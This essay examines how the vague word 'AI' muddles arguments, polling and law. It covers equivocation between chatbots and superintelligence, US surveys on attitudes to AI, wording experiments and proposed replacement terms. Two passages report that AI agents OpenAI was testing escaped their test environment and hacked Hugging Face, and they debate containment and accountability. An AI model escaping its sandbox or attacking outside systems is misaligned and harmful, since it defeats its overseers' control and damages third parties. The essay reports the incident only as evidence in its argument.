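People also apply arguments about today's chatbots to a hypothetical superintelligence, and vice versa. PC Gamer's *We need a better name for AI* recalls that Google's AI summaries once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce. A sceptic might conclude that AI this foolish can't endanger humanity. But people who worry about superintelligence mostly fear later systems, and an old search feature's mistakes reveal little about those. Someone who hears that AI might kill everyone can make the opposite mistake and become afraid of the chatbot on their phone.

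Huang made narrow AI and general AI look closer by changing the definitions. At a conference in September 2026, he agreed that artificial general intelligence had arrived. He explained that a driverless car only has to drive, not make him an omelette, and that he considered it superintelligent within that narrow field, with a tenth of the accidents that people have (龙, 2026, *黄仁勋发声*). He then called for less drama about AI. By Huang's standard, the chess program on a phone is also superintelligent. Driverless cars may well be safer than human drivers, but that is no reassurance about the kind of system people are worried about, which would outperform humans at everything.

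Journalists may have added to the confusion. In *"AI" discourse as misinformation*, an essay for Nieman Lab, Kaiser looked at US media coverage from November 2020 to November 2023 and found that reporters usually wrote "AI" rather than "generative AI" or "artificial general intelligence". He argues that readers then fill in the meaning from decades of films, so a story about a chatbot makes them think of Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* series. He considers this a form of misinformation and asks journalists to be more precise.

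Kaiser's data show which words journalists used, but not what readers understood by them. He suggests that imagination shapes opinion, noting that only 18% of Americans had used a large language model such as ChatGPT, while over half were concerned about AI. But people can have good reasons to worry about software they have never used, as when an illustrator loses a client to Midjourney. Neither of the two terms Kaiser recommends covers predictive AI, so a reporter writing about a bank's fraud checks would need a third. His figures are three years old, and newspapers may have become more careful since.

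### A Beatles song and a Hungarian accent

In June 2023, Paul McCartney told the BBC that AI had helped to make a last Beatles record. Imitations of famous singers were spreading online at the time, and some fans feared that a computer had faked John Lennon's voice. The voice was Lennon's own, from a cassette of the song, "Now and Then", that he recorded at home in the late 1970s, singing at the piano. The other Beatles tried to finish it in 1995 but gave up, partly because the tape was poor. By the 2020s, software developed for Peter Jackson's documentary *Get Back* could separate Lennon's voice from the piano. McCartney soon clarified that nothing on the record was artificial. The song came out that November and won a Grammy in 2025.

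*The Brutalist* is a film about a Hungarian architect who emigrates to the United States. In January 2025 its editor, Dávid Jancsó, revealed that the production had used the voice-generation program Respeecher to improve the Hungarian of its stars, Adrien Brody and Felicity Jones. This started an argument about whether Brody still deserved an Oscar, which he went on to win. PC Gamer defends the film's use of AI as thoughtful, because it kept the actors' performances and the team trained the software on data it had contributed. A separate argument concerned architectural drawings in the film, which the director said artists had made by hand.

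Headlines could describe both productions as using AI, but the software did different jobs. An award that wanted to exclude AI would have to decide what it objected to:

| Rule | Lennon's voice on "Now and Then" | The Hungarian in *The Brutalist* |
|---|---|---|
| No AI of any kind | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule |
| No generative AI | Probably complies, because the software isolated a real recording | Breaks the rule, because the software produced new speech |
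| No models trained on people's work without permission | Depends on the recordings used to train the software | Complies, if the production's own data were the only training data |
| No changes to a performance without consent | Lennon had died, but his family supported the release | Complies, because the actors took part in the process |

Comic-Con's ban on anything made even partly by AI might disqualify both if a music or film award adopted it, even though nobody had replaced Lennon or Brody. A ban on AI would also exclude an installation by the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, which PC Gamer mentions as another thoughtful use. They trained their model on recordings by choirs, which own the data in common. An artist whose only complaint is about consent should not object to the installation.

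A broad ban saves organisers from having to investigate how each program works or what its developers trained it on. They can also make exceptions for cases like "Now and Then". But entrants then have to guess what the exceptions will be, and honest ones may stay away because they once used software to clean up an old tape.

### When the move is fair

An argument can reasonably move from one kind of AI to another if something relevant connects them, and sometimes they are the same model. Luccioni and LaCroix mention that researchers have tried both large language models and small, efficient programs for detecting breast cancer in medical images. So someone who defends ChatGPT by talking about cancer detection might mean that ChatGPT itself can do it. They would then have to show that it does the job well, and preferably that a much smaller program couldn't do it as well with far less electricity.

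A complaint about generative AI can also extend to other systems when their developers did the same thing. Suppose a company trains a face-recognition system on photographs it copied from social media without asking. The system is predictive rather than generative, but anyone who objects to developers taking illustrations without permission has much the same reason to object to this.

In other cases, an objection to generative AI extends to other AI because the same company makes both or the same data centre runs both. An artist who thinks a developer has treated her badly can refuse to buy anything from it, including software that reads medical scans, but her reason doesn't apply to similar software from another firm. People who live near xAI's Colossus 1 data centre have protested against pollution from its gas turbines. The exhaust is the same whether the computers are writing poems or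 looking for tumours, though their use still matters when deciding whether the pollution is worth it.

An argument from chatbots to superintelligence can also be fair. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. If companies build much more capable systems by similar methods, this failure is some evidence of what could go wrong with them. The argument also depends on the premise that developers won't fix such problems before the systems become much more dangerous. When Klein raised the incident, Huang replied that containing such agents was an engineering problem, and that a laboratory unable to control its experiments should close, according to 冷眸. People who fear superintelligence are less confident that engineers will solve the problem in time, or that a laboratory would close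 if they didn't.

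## How far does the public share the opposition, and does the wording matter?

In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organisation, asked 3,488 American adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Fifty-two percent were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. The question didn't define AI, so someone worried about the image generator Midjourney and someone worried about killer robots could give the same answer.

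Nearly all the increase in concern came in one jump. Using the same question, Pew measured concern at 38% in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and at 52% the following summer. The figure has since stayed between 50% and 52%. The jump coincided with the arrival of chatbots, though that doesn't prove they caused it.

The total stayed flat, but concern changed considerably within age groups. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%.

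Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, also shows that the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Among all adults, the share fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, whereas Pew found a plateau.

### Different questions, different majorities

Whether most Americans are against AI depends a good deal on the answers a pollster offers. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 55% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Gallup let people answer that AI did equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose that. Quinnipiac did not, so people with mixed feelings had to pick a side or decline to. Gallup also asked about society in general rather than people's day-to-day lives.

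NBC News (2026) used a third method, asking registered voters to rate their feelings toward a list of people, groups and terms from very positive to very negative. Twenty-six percent felt positive about AI and 46% negative, according to The Washington Times (2026).

| Poll | Dates (2026) and sample | Question about AI | Negative | Mixed or neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June, 3,488 adults | More concerned or more excited about its increased use in daily life? | 52% | 37% | 9% |
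| Gallup | Published in July, US adults | More harm or more good? | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March, 1,397 adults | More harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | 55% | Not offered | 34% |
| NBC News | 27 February–3 March, 1,000 registered voters | Positive or negative feelings? | 46% | 27% | 26% |

The most striking headline about the NBC poll was Gizmodo's *People Hate AI Even More Than They Hate ICE, Poll Finds*. (ICE is the US immigration enforcement agency.) Gizmodo reported that only Iran and the Democratic Party rated worse than AI. The ranking appears to use positive ratings minus negative ones, which gives AI −20, the Republican Party −14 and Donald Trump −12. More voters felt negative about Trump (53%) and the Republicans (51%) than about AI (46%), but AI ranked lower mainly because fewer voters felt positive about it.

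Many people also have mixed feelings about AI. Quinnipiac asked about excitement and concern separately and found that 80% of adults were at least somewhat concerned about AI, while 35% were at least somewhat excited. Those figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults must have been both. An AI company and a protest group could each quote an accurate figure from the same poll to support its position.

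Americans seem to worry more about AI than people in most other places. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, note that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed in 2025. The median share who were more concerned than excited was 34%, compared with 50% in the United States and 16% in South Korea.

### What people have in mind

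In February 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 US adults what type of AI first came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer (29%), followed by robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%), and generative AI or large language models (6%). Only 1% mentioned medicine, and hardly anyone mentioned driverless cars.

About 42% of Americans think first of something generative when they think of AI. This partly supports Simon Willison's 2023 remark that people now take "AI" to mean generative models, but Pew has no earlier figure to compare it with. Few people name films first, which weakens the idea that readers picture Skynet whenever a newspaper mentions AI, though films may still affect how people feel about chatbots.

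Pollsters' definitions of AI have also changed. In 2021, Pew gave "recognizing speech or pictures" as examples of what the software does. Quinnipiac's 2026 definition mentions creating text and images, and making decisions. Someone could therefore answer the two polls differently without changing their mind about any particular program.

#### Asking about something more specific

Quinnipiac asked the same people whether AI would do more harm or more good in different parts of life. For education, 64% expected more harm and 27% expected more good, while for health care the answers were almost even, at 45% and 43%. Fox News found that answers also varied by topic when it polled 1,001 registered voters from 17 to 20 April. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that 63% thought AI hurt privacy and 13% thought it helped, but the two sides were only 5 points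 apart on its effect on people's daily lives.

These questions ask about AI in different settings but don't specify the kind of AI. "AI in health care" might mean a program that reads scans or a chatbot that gives medical advice. Quinnipiac did ask specifically about scans. If an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human, 81% would still want both to read their scans, 14% would want only the human, and 3% would want only the AI. People who expect harm from AI in general are evidently willing to have it read their scans if a person does too.

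People answer differently when asked about generated material. Among Quinnipiac's respondents, 38% wanted a federal ban on AI-generated images and audio in political advertisements, 45% wanted compulsory disclosure, and 11% wanted no regulation. Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2025), in *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, asked people in six countries how comfortable they were with news made with different amounts of AI. Sixty-two percent were comfortable with news made entirely by journalists, 43% with news made mostly by journalists with some help from AI, and 12% with news made entirely by AI. A question about "AI in news" would combine the last two categories.

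#### Did chatbots spoil the reputation of other AI?

If "AI" now makes people think of chatbots, dislike of chatbots could spread to software that works quite differently. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on this, from surveys of 1,514 Swiss adults in early 2022, before ChatGPT, and another 1,488 in summer 2023.

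All participants first read a definition of AI as software that learns from data and then makes decisions or predictions. Its examples included Alexa, self-driving cars and facial recognition, and it explicitly excluded machines like Skynet. Participants then rated how acceptable it would be for AI to make seven decisions, all of them jobs for predictive AI, such as whether to grant a loan, what illness a patient has, and whether to release a prisoner.

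Averaged over the seven decisions, the share of "not acceptable at all" answers about AI rose from 24% to 30%, and the share of answers that only a human should decide rose from 18% to 26%. In both years, acceptance was lowest for the most serious decisions, such as stopping a patient's therapy. University graduates hardly changed their views, while people with less education became more critical.

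Swiss adults became warier of loan and diagnostic software while the big news was about chatbots. This is consistent with feelings about one kind of AI spilling over to another, but there are other explanations. The press wrote far more about AI of every kind, including its failures. People may also have reasonably inferred that if a famous product from a rich company invents facts, a hospital's software might be less reliable than its makers claim.

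Baumann and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because by the second survey fewer than 4% of people had never heard of ChatGPT, too few for a useful comparison group. Asking half the sample about "statistical software" making the same decisions would have helped. If acceptance had fallen only for "AI", the word would be the likely cause.

### Why people use what they dislike

Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. Between the two surveys, Pew changed the question from whether people had ever used a chatbot to whether they ever do. The rise is probably real, because the old wording should have counted more people, including those who had tried one once and stopped. In the 2026 survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive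 one.

Some people both use AI and dislike it. Among those under 30, 66% use chatbots and 48% expect AI to harm society, so at least 14% must do both, and the true figure is probably much higher. The overall totals don't show this overlap, because the 49% and the 40% could be entirely different people.

#### Resentment of the companies

People may like the product but distrust the companies that sell it. Distrust is widespread. In Pew's February survey, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Only 5% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought the people leading AI's development represented their interests, while 47% thought they didn't and 46% said they didn't know enough to judge. Among those who said they knew a great deal about AI, 64% thought their interests weren't represented.

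Resentment explains changes over time less well. Pew's figure for distrust of companies was also 59% in 2024. Young adults are a partial exception. Gallup found that between 2025 and 2026, the share of them with no trust at all in businesses' use of AI rose from 29% to 41%, and the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose by 11 points. Either change could have caused the other, or young people's worries about finding a job could have caused both.

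#### Use under pressure

Some people use AI because a boss or client expects it, like the Chinese painter who felt he had no choice. Pew found that 38% of employed Americans use chatbots for work. A quarter of all chatbot users enjoy them "not too much" or "not at all". That would fit reluctant use, but people also don't much enjoy other work tools, such as spreadsheets.

Pressure to use AI at work does not seem to explain much of the dislike, because the people who use it more at work are not more hostile to it. In Quinnipiac's figures, 49% of white-collar workers use AI in their jobs, compared with 18% of blue-collar workers, but white-collar workers are more likely to expect it to do more good than harm in their daily lives (43% against 32%). Employed members of Generation Z, born from 1997 onwards, use it at work less than Millennials do, and they are no fonder of it. This is a rough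 test, because white-collar and blue-collar workers differ in many other ways, such as income. It also leaves out students, who may feel they have to use a chatbot because their classmates do.

People also face milder pressure to use AI from software they didn't choose. Sixty percent of Americans read the AI summaries at the top of search results, more than use chatbots. If someone reads a summary only because it appears above the other results, that is little evidence of their opinion of AI.

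#### Different things under one name

The third explanation is that people use AI for some purposes and dislike it for others. In a Pew survey, 61% of chatbot users said chatbots helped their own productivity and 9% said they hurt it. For creativity, the figures were 43% and 22%, though McClain and Park note that users under 30 were as likely to report harm as help.

People give gloomier answers when pollsters ask about the country as a whole. Seventy percent of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of workers were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Someone can, without contradiction, find ChatGPT useful for writing emails and fear what millions of people using it will do to the job market.

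This seems the best of the three explanations, but it combines two ideas that the polls can't fully separate. Some people may be judging the same chatbot both by how it helps them and by how it affects everyone. Others may be thinking of a chatbot when they report their use and of something else, such as faked videos, when they report their fears. To find out, a pollster would have to ask the same people about chatbots, image generators and fraud detection by name.

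#### People who stay away

Half of Americans don't use chatbots. In Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), *Why don't people use chatbots?*, 60% of these non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% worries about their personal information, 45% distrust of the answers, and only 3% concern that others would judge them. Most of the public apparently doesn't face the shaming that makes some artists hide their use of AI.

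Pew offered five possible reasons, and none of them concerned jobs or the use of people's work without permission. An illustrator who boycotts ChatGPT because OpenAI trained it on books without asking would have had to say she was uninterested or leave out her main reason. The public shares creative workers' fears about employment, but a general dislike of AI doesn't show whether people also share the objection to unlicensed training.

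### Experiments on wording

Experiments can test the effect of wording better than comparisons between polls, which differ in many other ways. An experiment can give randomly chosen groups the same information in different words, so that any difference in their answers beyond chance comes from the wording.

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments, with 397 and 622 people, in which they varied only the name they gave a decision-making system (*"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*). The name affected how people saw the system's properties, such as its complexity, and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it. This is good evidence that names can matter, but the experiments predate ChatGPT, when "AI" had different associations, so the results may not hold now.

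#### Describing AI as if it were a person

Critics of AI hype often object to anthropomorphic language, which describes software as if it were human. They fear that readers will overestimate a model that is said to "think". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and kept 815 who passed a reading test.

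Hou and colleagues had participants answer questions about AI, read seven or eight pages drawn from published articles, and then answer more questions. Some read about large language models and others about recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy. The researchers edited each set of articles into two versions. One version says that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other says that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

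They then compared how much the two groups' answers had changed, the same difference-in-differences method that Goldberg and Lam used on stock pictures. To judge the results they used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

$$BF_{10} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{the wording has an effect})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{the wording has no effect})}$$

A Bayes factor of 10 means that the results are ten times as likely if the wording matters as if it doesn't, and a factor of one tenth means the reverse. Unlike an ordinary significance test, which can only find an effect or fail to find one, a Bayes factor can show whether the data support there being no effect.

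With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, and whether it is good for society. The evidence was inconclusive on the thirteenth, whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, there was weak evidence of an effect on the teacher measure, which is unsurprising given the number of comparisons.

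A few pages of reading did change opinions when Hou and colleagues gave another group articles warning of catastrophe, including a comparison with nuclear weapons. The group's 97 members then had a much lower opinion of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000). They also lost confidence in safety testing, but that result is less reliable because the questions on testing differed before and after the reading. Hou and colleagues also report strong evidence that this group began to describe chatbots in more human terms, although the Bayes factor they give is only 2.7.

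The experiment shows that what an article claims about AI matters much more, at least straight away, than whether it says a model "thinks". Years of reading such phrases could still have an effect that a single sitting doesn't. The experiment also didn't test the word "AI" itself. All the participants knew they were reading about AI, so the null result doesn't show that a different name for the field would make no difference.

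#### Labelling a picture "AI-created"

A label on a picture has a clearer effect. In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) showed people only AI-generated paintings, each randomly labelled "human-created" or "AI-created". On average, people liked the paintings more when they believed a human had made them, and also found them more beautiful, more profound and worth more.

This effect differs in kind from the one Langer and colleagues studied. "Algorithm" and "AI" can name the same program, so a change in trust looks like a mistake. But "human-created" and "AI-created" describe different origins, and many people care about a picture's origin for its own sake, as the anger over the completion of Keith Haring's painting showed. The viewers' mistake was believing a false label, and if they had known the truth, they would presumably have rated all the paintings lower.

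The result counts against the claim that generated pictures are visibly worse, because people preferred the paintings labelled as human-made even though those were generated too.

### What a legislator can learn from a poll on "AI"

Question wording can't explain the 14-point jump in Pew's poll between December 2022 and August 2023, because it didn't change. Human-like descriptions of AI had no detectable effect of their own in 2026. So the public probably didn't turn against AI merely because journalists wrote that it "thinks" or "hallucinates". The topic of the question matters much more. In Quinnipiac's poll, replacing "health care" with "education" raised the share expecting more harm than good by 19 points, which is more than the total rise in concern Pew has measured since 2021.

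Americans are uneasy about AI, and few are enthusiastic. Most would also welcome more regulation of some kind. Seventy-four percent told Quinnipiac that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. But 67% told Pew they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively, so people who favor regulation in general may not support a particular agency or bill.

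Broad survey questions are a poor guide to what a rule should cover. The finding that 80% of Americans were concerned about AI doesn't show which uses they opposed. Quinnipiac found that 51% opposed the military's using AI to choose targets and 36% supported it, while 45% supported its use for military surveillance and 44% opposed it.

Poll answers are more useful when the question closely resembles a possible law. The figures on political advertisements show that 83% want either a ban or disclosure, and that a ban alone lacks a majority. A legislator who wanted to make developers get permission before training on novels would need a poll that asks about that requirement. The question should preferably mention what the requirement might cost, because people who want artists to be paid may feel differently if it makes their chatbot more expensive.

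## Should people stop saying "AI"?

In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law stopped using the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". Its director set out four rules for staff in *Artifice and Intelligence* (Tucker, 2022). Staff should describe what the software does, say what they can't find out because a company or government keeps it secret, name the company that makes the software, and never write as if the software acted by itself.

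Under these rules, "employers are using AI to analyze workers' emotions" grows from eight words to 44. In the longer version, companies advertise the software as able to label emotions in photographs and video, and outsiders don't know how it works because the companies call the method a trade secret. A reader of the short version would probably assume the software works.

The experiments on wording give only limited support for such care, because describing AI in human terms hardly changed readers' opinions. But a manager deciding whether to buy the emotion software still needs to know what it does.

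### "AI" as a marketing term

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna write in *The AI Con* (2025) that "AI" is a marketing term and "doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies". Creative Good's *Let's call AI something else* (2025) quotes the passage.

According to Bender, the marketing works because people understand language by imagining a mind behind the words, even when the words come from a program. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple chatbot that turned its users' statements into questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. ChatGPT gives a much stronger impression of intelligence. If a program that scores job applicants is also called "AI", its seller can benefit from that impression, even if the program has little else in common with ChatGPT.

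In *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an extract from their book, Bender and Hanna accept some uses of machine learning, such as spell-checkers and software that shows radiologists which parts of a scan need most attention. They object when sellers promise too much and people get hurt. In 2017, for example, Israeli authorities arrested a Palestinian man who had captioned a picture of himself next to a bulldozer "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software had translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them", and nobody checked with an Arabic speaker.

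That software already had a modest and accurate name, machine translation, and the authorities still believed its output. Better names alone won't stop people from trusting software too much.

The marketing value of "AI" also rises and falls. Bender notes that researchers kept working on practical problems during the field's lean periods, known as AI winters, but often dropped the label. The label may now be a disadvantage for a company selling pictures, since people like a painting less when they believe AI made it.

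### Specific names in law

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Consumer Federation of America, two American advocacy groups, want legislators to name particular systems. *Specific Terms for Specific Risks* (Williams and Winters, 2025), written for the two groups, argues that a bill about "AI" sounds like a referendum on technological progress, so its opponents can claim that it might delay a cure for cancer. Opponents would find that harder to say about a ban on faked intimate pictures or a rule requiring developers to test hiring software for bias.

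EPIC has since published a model law of this kind, the People-First Chatbot Bill, which treats chatbots as products and makes developers liable for the harm they cause (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, 2026).

Williams and Winters also say that none of the "AI bills" in the 2025 session covered everything people call AI. This somewhat weakens their complaint, because legislators were already choosing particular systems, and the vagueness was mainly in how people talked about the bills. Their own umbrella term, "automated systems", is no more precise than "AI" and could even include a washing machine, but it has the advantage of not suggesting intelligence.

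### Does protest against "AI" help the companies?

Luccioni and LaCroix make a bolder claim, that people who protest against "AI" are helping the companies they oppose. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. "AI" doesn't refer to one kind of thing.
2. Public alarm treats it as a single menacing agent, and much of that alarm is a moral panic, out of proportion to the harm.
3. The heads of AI companies encourage the alarm, because a product that could destroy civilisation must be powerful and therefore valuable.
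4. So people who protest against "AI" make the companies' story more believable and the companies stronger.
5. Laws about "AI" will fail, because there is no single thing for them to govern.

Treating a loose category as one thing with its own powers and intentions is called reification. The earlier examples of equivocation support the claim that "AI" covers very different things, but the rest of the argument is more doubtful.

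#### Is it a panic?

The sociologist Stanley Cohen popularized the idea of a moral panic in his 1972 book on the mods and rockers, two British youth groups. In his account, newspapers exaggerate a small incident, public figures condemn a group as a threat to society, experts propose remedies, and the new controls often outlast the fear. Luccioni and LaCroix admit that AI fits this pattern imperfectly. The supposed threat is software rather than an unpopular group, and its makers are among the people raising the alarm.

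They also accept that many complaints are justified, including those about pollution and the use of artists' work, so their charge of panic applies mainly to fears of catastrophe. Whether those fears are excessive depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and calling them a panic assumes that one is unlikely.

There is better evidence that opposition to AI is often moral. Researchers analysed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that AI was moralised at levels comparable to genetically modified organisms and vaccines, ranking above both, according to their summary in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026). *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* describes their surveys, in which most participants did not oppose using AI. But most of those who did said they would still oppose it if it proved beneficial.

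That can be reasonable, even if it may sound like panic. If someone thinks developers wronged artists by taking their work, the usefulness of the resulting software gives her no reason to change her mind.

The researchers also found that a single underlying factor best explained attitudes to AI in art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. People who opposed one use tended to oppose the others, which gives some support to the idea that they react to "AI" as one thing. But a shared factor can have several explanations, as *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) points out about intelligence tests. Distrust of the same few companies could produce the same pattern. People can evidently tell uses apart, since most Americans would let AI help read their scans. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (Eriksson, 2025), a study of 587 Americans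 and 100 applications, argues that people's moral judgments of different uses are systematic and predictable.

Defenders of technology, too, accuse its critics of panic. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* applies the charge to fears that might lead governments to halt progress, but accepts that many critics are level-headed. In *Moral Panic, Moral Imagination*, Watters complains that people use the phrase "moral panic" to dismiss critics of technology as successors to those who feared comic books and rock and roll.

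#### Do the warnings come from people who profit?

Luccioni and LaCroix say that warnings about catastrophe come mainly from the chief executives, chief scientists and major investors of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But they don't count the warnings, and their introduction mentions revered researchers and open letters with thousands of signatures. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known of these researchers, is a professor in Montreal and founded Mila, the institute where vandals wrote about burning data centres. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

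Academics can also gain attention and funding by warning of danger, and a person's motive doesn't settle whether a warning is true. If a chemical company warned that its own factory might explode, the neighbours might suspect it of wanting a subsidy, but they would still want someone to inspect the factory.

#### Does alarm make a company more valuable?

Luccioni and LaCroix say that it does, but give no evidence from share prices or investment. Microsoft announced in January 2023 that it intended to put $10 billion into OpenAI, as Bender and Hanna mention, and the best-known open letters about catastrophic risk didn't appear until that March and May. ChatGPT was less than two months old when Microsoft made the announcement, and its popularity was an obvious attraction.

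Luccioni and LaCroix's list of alarming headlines includes one about Anthropic warning of "existential risks to humanity" in a filing. Companies list risks in filings for investors partly because investors may sue over any they leave out, so the warning is weak evidence of a marketing campaign.

Alarm seems to damage AI's reputation with the public, as the articles about catastrophe did in the experiment on wording. The Atlas Society's *Why AI's Biggest Problem May Be Its Own Rhetoric* suggests that the industry is hurting itself with its triumphant and anxious talk. The Atlas Society promotes the ideas of Ayn Rand, so hostility to business is unlikely to explain its criticism. But investors may react to the same warning in the opposite way, so Luccioni and LaCroix could still be right about them.

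They have a stronger case on regulation. Licences and costly safety rules can favour large laboratories, which can afford lawyers, over small competitors. But they acknowledge that this depends on how governments design the rules.

They also worry that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Schneider's *Shells and peripherals* cites a paper by Janet Vertesi and colleagues that calls problems like extinction "decoys". Yet Luccioni and LaCroix describe opposition to data centres as one of the most bipartisan issues in the 2026 US midterm elections, and report that San Francisco, New York State and Thailand have temporarily halted construction. So people have paid attention to data centres' use of energy and water, though they might have paid even more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

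#### What do protesters mean by "AI"?

For many protesters, "AI" means an industry. Steinbrueck (2026) says in *Talking about 'AI'* that people who refuse to use AI associate the word with generative AI companies, their treatment of workers and the environment, and figures such as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Someone who writes "fuck AI" in this sense is attacking companies, like someone who writes "fuck Big Oil", and isn't attributing intentions to software. Luccioni and LaCroix's paper opens with a photograph of this slogan on a window in Montreal, beside "social war on the smart city" and an anarchist symbol, and the person who wrote it was probably not trying to promote AI companies.

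A vague slogan can also work. In August 2020, British students who couldn't sit their exams because of the pandemic received grades from an algorithm that relied partly on their schools' earlier results. Bender and Hanna recall that hundreds of students chanted "Fuck the algorithm!" outside the prime minister's residence. The authorities then replaced the grades with teachers' assessments. "Algorithm" is at least as vague as "AI", but everyone knew which algorithm the students meant and who could withdraw its results. When people protest against AI in general, there is no one person they obviously need to persuade.

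Luccioni and LaCroix are more convincing about responsibility. They say that when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, calling the agents "rogue" made OpenAI's security failure look like a quirk of the software. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) warns of a similar problem in policy documents. The experiment on wording found no effect on whom readers blamed, but it tested ordinary readers, not people who write policies or investigate accidents. Writers can easily avoid the risk by saying that OpenAI failed to contain its agents.

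#### Must laws about "AI" fail?

Luccioni and LaCroix say that if "AI" isn't a unified class of technologies, policy on it will "systematically (and necessarily) fail". But governments regulate aspirin, insulin and heroin as drugs, though the three have little chemistry in common. A broad law can give an agency authority over drugs and let it set different rules for each one. The main US law on medicines defines a drug largely by its intended use, so legislators didn't have to find an ingredient that all drugs share.

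Luccioni and LaCroix use drugs as an example of a moral panic. They say that the rhetoric of the US war on drugs helped to justify mass imprisonment. Legislators can evidently regulate a loose category such as drugs, but they can also do it badly.

The paper's recommendations are more moderate than its prediction of certain failure. Luccioni and LaCroix approve of a British law against models that generate child sexual abuse material and a Colorado law on discrimination by hiring software. They also admire the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, because scientific panels regularly reviewed progress and proposed amendments. A law that imposed the same duties on a spam filter and a chatbot might well fail, but that is a reason to give them different duties.

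### Reasons to keep the word

If an illustrator says that AI took her biggest client and a friend replies that she means a diffusion model, he may be right, but they are now discussing terminology instead of her income. In *Should we even call it AI?*, the blogger thudfactor describes the habit of correcting everyone who calls a large language model "AI" as language-policing, and would rather save corrections for people who think the software is conscious.

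Brajeshwar (*Why "AI" instead of "LLM"*) says "AI" because people understand it. Krycho (*Naming Policy*) instead writes "large language models", because he thinks the word "intelligence" implies too much. Willison (2024, *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence*) agrees that there are good arguments against the term but would rather spend his time explaining what the software can do. He apologised for having dismissed the dispute over the name as unhelpful, and now calls his choice a personal one.

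Many critics of the term could accept this compromise, in which people choose their own words carefully without interrupting anyone else. Tucker changed her own organisation's language but said she wasn't trying to establish new taboos. Steinbrueck co-founded AI Myths, a website that attacks myths about AI, including the idea that the term has a clear meaning. But the site's *The term AI has a clear meaning* concedes that trying to define a vague word precisely is often pointless.

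### What the substitute words single out

People who avoid "AI" choose different replacements because they object to different things. "Slop" usually means material that someone has generated carelessly and in bulk. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji mention "workslop", which looks useful but which colleagues have to check and clean up. A writer in the Mail & Guardian uses "botlicker" for people who gush about AI, but calls the software itself "contemporary machine learning technologies".

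Bender suggests thinking of the image generator DALL-E as a "synthetic media extruding machine", according to GeekWire. "Synthetic media" refers to where a picture came from, so it applies to good pictures as well as bad ones. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) use the term "probabilistic automation systems", which draws attention to chance. Tucker rejects even "machine learning" because it sounds like something a computer does on its own, and suggests "machine training" instead.

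The more common terms cover different things:

| Term | A polished picture from Midjourney | A chatbot's correct answer | A bank's fraud check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slop | Only if the speaker calls all generated art slop | No | No |
| Synthetic media | Yes | Yes | No |
| Large language model | No | Yes | Usually no |
| Machine learning | Yes | Yes | Usually yes |
| Automated system | Yes | Yes | Yes |

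An artist who attacks generated pictures as slop has a good argument only while the pictures are bad. If she really objects to developers using her work without permission, or to losing clients, a better generator won't satisfy her and may make things worse. None of the terms in the table covers her complaint about consent, so she would have to say something like "models trained on unlicensed work".

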